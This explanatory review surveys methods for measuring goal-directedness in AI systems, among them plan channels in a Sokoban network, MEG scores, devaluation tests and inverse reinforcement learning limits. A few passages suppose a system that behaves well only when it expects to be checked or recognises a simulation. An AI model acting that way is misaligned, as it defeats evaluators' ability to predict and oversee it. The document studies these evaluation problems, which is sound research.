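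*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), suggests that the probes were part of the problem. The team read the plans directly from individual channels of the network, each of which holds one number per square. High activity in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The older probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan. In a comparable test, editing the agent's channels directly worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits using the older probe.

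They also worked out much of how the network constructs a plan:

1. Activity starts next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each path by a square at a time, and prefer straight lines to turns.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path that hits them and erases it, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

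The researchers checked this account by intervening on the network. Erasing what the plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. When they forced the activity at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. The activity also faded along long paths. Strengthening the relevant weights by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve one kind of zigzag level up to 25 squares wide instead of 15.

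Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. This is roughly what this report means by an internal optimiser. The network holds alternative routes, rejects those that fail and chooses between the rest, but it is less clear that it compares their outcomes. Every step in Sokoban reduces the reward, yet the plan channels don't encode the length of a path, and the network usually takes the shorter path only because it connects first. When the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, each two squares short of the target, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7.

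The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. In the later account, the network does have competing plans and a way to choose between them, but the choice depends on the strength of activity rather than an estimate of total reward. Whether that counts as comparing outcomes is partly a matter of definition, and Rajcic and Søgaard think mechanistic accounts of goal-directedness generally have this problem of where to draw the line.

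The account also doesn't explain how the network determines when to switch between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter the plan. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks with the same architecture, but a language model could work very differently. Still, the evidence for planning is much stronger for this agent than for GPT-OSS-20B, because the researchers can change a specific plan and predict what the agent will do.

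### Calibrating a score against a known mechanism

Researchers could use these networks to calibrate behavioural scores. Researchers who know that one network searches for routes and another follows fixed rules can check whether a score distinguishes the two. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a behavioural goal-directedness score for the Sokoban network, or for any other trained network whose mechanism is known in as much detail.

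The closest attempts used simpler systems. MacDermott and colleagues scored tables of moves in CliffWorld, and Xu and Rivera's classifiers gave Taxi policies about the same scores with and without tree search. The forum post *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies* also describes such classifiers. They learn from labels that record how someone produced each policy rather than how the policy chooses its moves.

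Calculating known-utility MEG for the Sokoban network looks feasible. An eight-by-eight board allows at most about 38 million arrangements of the agent and four boxes, and fewer with walls. That is far more than CliffWorld's 40 squares, but the rules are simple and the rewards are known. GD would be harder to measure, because Everitt and colleagues' method needs separate tests of the abilities a task requires, and it isn't obvious how to divide Sokoban into such tests.

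Researchers would also need to score a second network that plays about as well by known rules, without search. A high score for the Sokoban planner would mean little unless this second network scored lower. Researchers could try to make one by training a small network to imitate the planner's moves, but they would have to examine its internals too, because it might also learn to plan. They could then score both networks on larger levels or unfamiliar layouts, where fixed rules should start to fail.

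## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Larger Sokoban levels could separate a planner from a network with fixed rules, because the two should start to move differently. Where they move in the same way, no behavioural score can separate them. If a score depends only on a system's policy π and its environment E, including any utility function the analyst has chosen, it is some function f(π, E). The planner and the lookup table copied from it have the same π on their grid, so they get the same score even though different mechanisms produce their moves. This also holds for random policies, because two systems with the same action probabilities produce the same distribution of runs, and scores estimated from samples differ only by chance.

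This argument applies to every version of MEG, the odds that Orseau and colleagues calculate, and Xu and Rivera's score for policies. It also applies to GD, incoherence and drift, as long as the two systems respond identically in every part of the test, including GD's subtasks. A table that stored only the planner's moves in the whole task would fail the subtasks, which would distinguish it from the planner.

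The argument doesn't apply to two kinds of evidence: behaviour in situations where the systems would act differently, such as a grid with a moved wall, and evidence from inside the system, obtained by probing or editing its activations. Timing could sometimes help too, because a policy doesn't specify how long a system takes to choose. A planner might need longer when the route is long, while a table finds every entry equally fast.

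### Reversing the mouse's controls

The three-square mouse example shows how changing the environment can separate two systems, and how a score can hide the difference. Two mice always go towards the cheese, and each has a MEG of 0.69 nats. An experimenter then reverses the controls, so that trying to go left moves a mouse right, and vice versa. One mouse notices and reverses its moves, while the other keeps its old habit. The scores below are this reference's own calculations, based on MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

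| Mouse, after the reversal | Reaches the cheese | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the change | Always | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| Keeps its habit | Never | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The second mouse now moves exactly as a perfect cheese-avoider would. The model agent with β at minus infinity predicts these moves with certainty, so the score is 0 − ln(1/2) = 0.69. Unsigned MEG is therefore the same for both mice, before and after the reversal, although only one of them still gets the cheese. The signed variant distinguishes them because the second mouse's average utility is −1, below a random mouse's average of 0.

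Unsigned MEG also gives odd results while the first mouse is still learning. The mouse scores 0.19 if it has adapted in a fifth of trials but 0 if it has adapted in half, so an experimenter who measured it at that point would find no sign of a goal.

Xu and Rivera ran essentially the same experiment on Taxi by swapping each policy's actions in pairs. A taxi with swapped actions drives the same routes as the original taxi would with reversed controls. Their classifier's scores did not change, so, like unsigned MEG, it did not detect the difference.

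Passing the test doesn't prove that a mouse compares outcomes. A mouse with the rule "if the last trial ended without cheese, do the opposite from now on" would adapt after a single failure. Failing doesn't prove that a mouse has no goal either, because even a perfect planner would miss the cheese on the first trial if nothing warned it of the change.

### Devaluation tests for habits

Psychologists use a related experiment, the *devaluation test*, to separate goals from habits in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or pairing the food with illness, and return the rat to the lever. It should now press less if it had been pressing to get the food, but carry on if pressing has become a habit. The experimenters deliver no food at this stage, because a rat that received the unwanted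 food could learn from it to press less, even if it had been pressing out of habit.

Reversing the controls changes which action leads to the cheese, but devaluation changes how much the mouse wants it, so the analyst has to decide which utility function to use. Suppose a mouse is sick of cheese and now avoids it. Under the old utility function, its signed MEG falls from 0.69 to −0.69, though it may be pursuing what it wants as well as ever. Under one updated to match its new tastes, it scores 0.69, and a mouse that is also sick of cheese but still runs to it out of habit scores −0.69. The analyst therefore has to know that the mouse's tastes have changed before using the score to tell which mouse acts out of habit.

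The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, whom Rajcic and Søgaard cite, argue that intentionality in animals can be tested only under strict laboratory conditions. If they are right, running towards food is not enough to show that an animal intends to get it.

An experimenter can devalue an outcome for an AI system by changing the task. Arghal and colleagues did something like this when they left a useless key in their mazes, and the model's detours to it look like a habit. But their prompt still described keys and doors, whereas rats in a devaluation test have experienced the change in the food's value. A fairer test would tell the model plainly that the key was useless.

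### Defining an agent by how it adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of test into its definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, even if it stops the water completely.

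Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that always chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability of ending up on the chosen side fell to 0.25, choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time and choosing left 70%. A mouse that knew about the change would switch to left.

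The method treats the rule behind each variable as another variable, called a *mechanism variable*. In the mouse example, these are the slipperiness of the ice, how likely the cheese is to be in each place, and the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records whether the policy responds. The experimenter also cuts links in the diagram to find out what the mouse is ultimately after. The mouse cares where it ends up only because of the cheese, so it would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese. A variable counts as the agent's utility if the agent still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut the variable's links to everything it affects.

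MEG can't show whether the mouse wants the cheese itself or only relief from hunger. An experimenter could settle this by supplying cheese that doesn't relieve hunger and checking whether the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to recommender systems. Tom Everitt, one of the group, had earlier proposed with others that developers train a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers would probably build that model from past clicks. If people's opinions began to respond differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, which can be interpreted as goal-directed influence.

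The agent has to be aware of a change to adapt to it, for example by learning over repeated trials. Thermostats are therefore a borderline case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with its design process is one. Similarly, they conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes.

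That conclusion makes it hard to tell whether a finished network has a goal. A frozen network may still behave differently when its prompt includes a message that the controls are reversed. The network has adapted if the analyst treats the reversal as a change of mechanism, but not if the analyst treats the message as an ordinary input, because the policy already specifies what to do with and without it. If the reversal is treated as a change of mechanism, a lookup table with a second set of moves for reversed controls could also count as an agent.

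MacDermott and colleagues object to this sort of arbitrariness, pointing out that Kenton and colleagues (who included MacDermott) never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They also object that Kenton and colleagues look for the agent's utility among the variables already in the model, whereas MEG adds it as a hypothesis about the agent's mind. They call that method theoretical and say MEG is straightforward to implement. This last objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because nobody seems to have published a MEG score for a trained network.

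The method's proofs also assume that agents choose equilibrium policies, in the game-theoretic sense, so they don't cover a mouse that adapts imperfectly. When two agents share a utility function, such as a person and a robot that both want what the person wants, the method wrongly identifies them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on which variables are in the model. If the analyst leaves out the real utility, the method labels its direct causes as utilities instead.

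### Scores depend on where the agent goes

MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG's main drawback is that it may not generalise beyond the situations in which it was measured. MEG averages over the situations the system itself brings about, so two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores.

In an invented example, a mouse starts in a hall with two doors. Behind each door there is cheese, which the mouse can reach only by picking the right one of four directions ten times in a row. Two mice have the same policy everywhere except in the hall. Behind door A they always pick correctly, and behind door B they move at random. One mouse always goes through door A and scores 10 · ln 4 = 13.9 nats. Its choice of door adds nothing to the score, because the cheese behind door B would have been just as good. The other mouse always goes through door B and gets the cheese about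 once in a million trials, no more often than a mouse that makes every move at random, so it scores 0.

Both numbers are correct, since the second mouse never shows its skill when it starts in the hall. But an evaluator who tested it only from there would be surprised by its behaviour if door B were later locked. If the experimenter instead starts each mouse behind door A half the time and behind door B the other half, both mice score 6.2 nats. The warmth-seeker that fetches cheese whenever it expects someone to check creates the same problem deliberately.

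MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how a system's behaviour changes under interventions, but leave this to future work. It might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones that only correlate with the true goals in the original setting. The score would then also depend on which interventions the analyst chose.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

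Even someone who knew exactly how an agent behaves everywhere in one environment might not know its goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions are interchangeable, in the sense that they rank all policies in the same order. Two reward functions do this if and only if an analyst can turn one into the other using these changes:

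- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** gives each state *s* a number Φ(s) and adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to s′. Here γ is the *discount rate*, the share of a reward's value that remains if it comes one step later.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

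As an example of potential shaping, let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 1 in the warm corner and 0 elsewhere. A mouse then gains 0.9 for stepping into the corner, loses 0.1 for every step it stays there and loses 1 when it leaves. If it starts elsewhere, these rewards and penalties cancel out after discounting, however it moves. The new reward function seems to be about warmth, but it gives the mouse no reason to behave differently.

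This much ambiguity is harmless if the agent behaves exactly like one of the model agents with a known β, because an analyst who knows its whole policy can then recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. An analyst who instead assumes perfectly optimal behaviour learns less, because different goals can share the same best policy. For example, watching a mouse that always gets the cheese doesn't show whether it would rather be warm or cold when there is no cheese.

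Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their analysis covers perfect optimality, the β model and maximum causal entropy. They call a model robust to a particular error if an analyst who makes that error always infers a reward function within some fixed distance of the true one. This distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same.

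A wrong assumption about how an agent makes choices can lead to a wrong conclusion about its goals. Suppose a large piece of cheese, worth 2 to a mouse, is eight steps away, and a small piece, worth 1, is one step away. If the mouse discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the large piece is now worth 2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.86 and the small one 0.90, so the mouse goes to the small piece. An analyst who assumes the mouse is perfectly patient will wrongly conclude that it prefers small pieces of cheese.

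Learning the model of behaviour from the same data doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that an analyst with a general preference for simple explanations can't learn both the reward function and the model of behaviour from a single set of data. For example, the mouse that misses the cheese after the reversal could be a competent mouse that hates cheese or an incompetent one that loves it, and its moves fit both descriptions equally well.

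These results matter most for MEG when the utility function is unknown, because MEG then searches for the best-fitting goal using the same kind of behaviour model. In CliffWorld, the best-fitting utility function was already a poor indicator of the actual goal.

### Choosing environments that reveal the goal

A single environment leaves the goal uncertain partly because it never offers some of the relevant choices, but an experimenter who designs the environment can add them. Suppose a mouse likes cheese best, an empty corner least and warmth somewhere in between. The experimenter assigns cheese a value of 1 and the empty corner a value of 0, then offers the mouse a choice between certain warmth and a gamble with equal chances of cheese and the empty corner. The mouse's choice shows whether warmth is worth more or less than 0.5 to it. The next gamble offers a 75% chance of cheese if the mouse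 chose warmth, or a 25% chance if it chose the gamble. Each choice halves the remaining range, so after ten choices the experimenter knows the value of warmth to within about 0.001.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on how to resolve this kind of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The calculation for warmth works only if the mouse understands the odds, always picks what it prefers and doesn't change its behaviour because it is in an experiment. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee for a capable AI system. The calculation also assumes that the mouse has a stable utility function, but whether it has one is part of what a goal-directedness score is meant to measure.

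### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer could predict about a system if they knew its goal. They assume that the system behaves as though it has an internal model of the world and always takes the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can measure this utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and knows the results of every action in the training environment. The system is also *grounded* in that environment, meaning that its beliefs about what its actions do there are correct. The observer wants to rule out at least one action the system might take in a new environment.

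Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Among the 40% of patients with a particular level of blood pressure, B always works and A works half of the time. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

For the 40% who would have had that level anyway, training shows that B is better, by an amount that comes to 0.2 when averaged over all patients. Nothing in training shows how the other 60% would respond at the new level. B might help all of them and A none, or the reverse. The AI could therefore believe that B's advantage over A is anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

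Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the training data perfectly. Under the first, B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so the AI would choose B. Under the second, B would work for 40% and A for 80%, so it would choose A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has.

When the change sets some variable to a known value, their theorem lets us rule out an action if and only if some alternative has a higher expected utility under every internal model that fits the data. In this example, more than two-thirds of the training patients would need to have the new blood pressure level already, if the treatments worked as well in that group as before. Behaviour is thus more informative about new settings that resemble common situations in training.

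The range also narrows if the AI has correct beliefs in more training environments. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action. The same is true if the AI pursues its own proxy for health and the observer doesn't know how that proxy relates to the measured outcome. But the data are still of some use if the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good. The lower limit on B's advantage then drops from −0.4 to −0.64.

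These limits are worst-case because they allow any internal model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer with good reason to expect a simple model could often predict more. Still, the results show that even if an evaluator correctly found that a system maximises a known utility function, they could not predict from that alone how it will act after deployment. Its actions also depend on its beliefs, as they do for the planner with the mistaken map.

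### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and reject objective measurement, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. They argue against behavioural methods on the grounds that an analyst can always make a goal more specific, for example by asking whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and that this process has no natural end. They also think that several descriptions of the same behaviour can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. In their view, anyone who claims that a score reveals an underlying property of the system has therefore departed from Dennett's account.

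On one view, examining a network's internals doesn't help either, because different networks, or even different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways. A probe that works on one may therefore fail on another. A goal can also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.

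To test the first of these points, Rajcic and Søgaard trained as many as 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

A simpler explanation is that raw weights are a poor place to look for a goal. In a linear network with several layers, many different sets of weights compute the same function. Multiplying the layers together would give a single set of numbers that defines the network's boundary between categories. If the two tasks require different boundaries, those numbers should show which task the network learned. Sorting points into categories is also a very limited example of a goal. The researchers who found plans in the Sokoban networks read them from activations, not from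 raw weights. The variety of possible mechanisms makes a universal goal detector unlikely, but researchers can still study one network at a time.

An experimenter could also answer many of the questions about the mouse. Replacing the cheese with a fresh piece would show whether the mouse wants that particular piece, and replacing it with a yellow block of wood would show whether the mouse is following the colour. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the list of such questions never ends, but an evaluator only needs to answer those that affect what the system might do where people will use it. Rajcic and Søgaard also compare the mouse to an astronaut heading for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. No experiment on her route could tell those two destinations apart, but they are the same planet, so nothing she does depends on which name is correct.

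Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, where researchers can watch for features such as persistence without assuming that the systems have mental states. They accept that people may come to use AI systems in ways that the simulations did not cover. The proposal seems useful, but it still relies on behaviour, so it could not distinguish a planner from a lookup table that matched it throughout the simulation. A system that recognised the simulation could also behave well until the simulation ended.

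The practical disagreement is smaller than their conclusion suggests, because they say they are open to treating goal-directedness scores as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the scores only in suitable settings. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published reply to their paper.

### Behaviour or structure

Some alignment researchers would not regard the identical-policy argument as a problem. For them, goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, so two systems that would act identically in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, whatever happens inside them. They worry about goal-directed systems because of what those systems might do, and a difference that never affects behaviour can't make a system more dangerous. They still value internal evidence, but only as a way to predict behaviour, since nobody can watch a system in every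 situation.

Others reply that such perfectly matched pairs don't occur in practice. A lookup table for every possible maze is too large to store, and for a system with broad abilities, there may be no feasible way to match its behaviour everywhere without doing much the same computation. Real pairs match during a test and differ elsewhere, so knowing how each one works is very useful. For example, a few games may not reveal whether a Go program searches ahead, but knowing whether it does would help to predict how it would handle an unfamiliar position.

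Both sides therefore have a reason to examine a system's internals. MacDermott and colleagues agree that understanding a network's algorithm could show which variables the network is directed at, in a way that holds up when conditions change. In 2024, however, they considered behavioural methods more tractable. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

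Even if a lookup table copied a planner's behaviour perfectly, the two would respond differently when developers retrained or edited them. Changing the planner's goal from cheese to warmth would redirect all its moves, while changing one entry in the table would redirect only one. Someone who defines goal-directedness by behaviour could count these responses as behaviour, but a researcher would need access to the system's internals to observe them.
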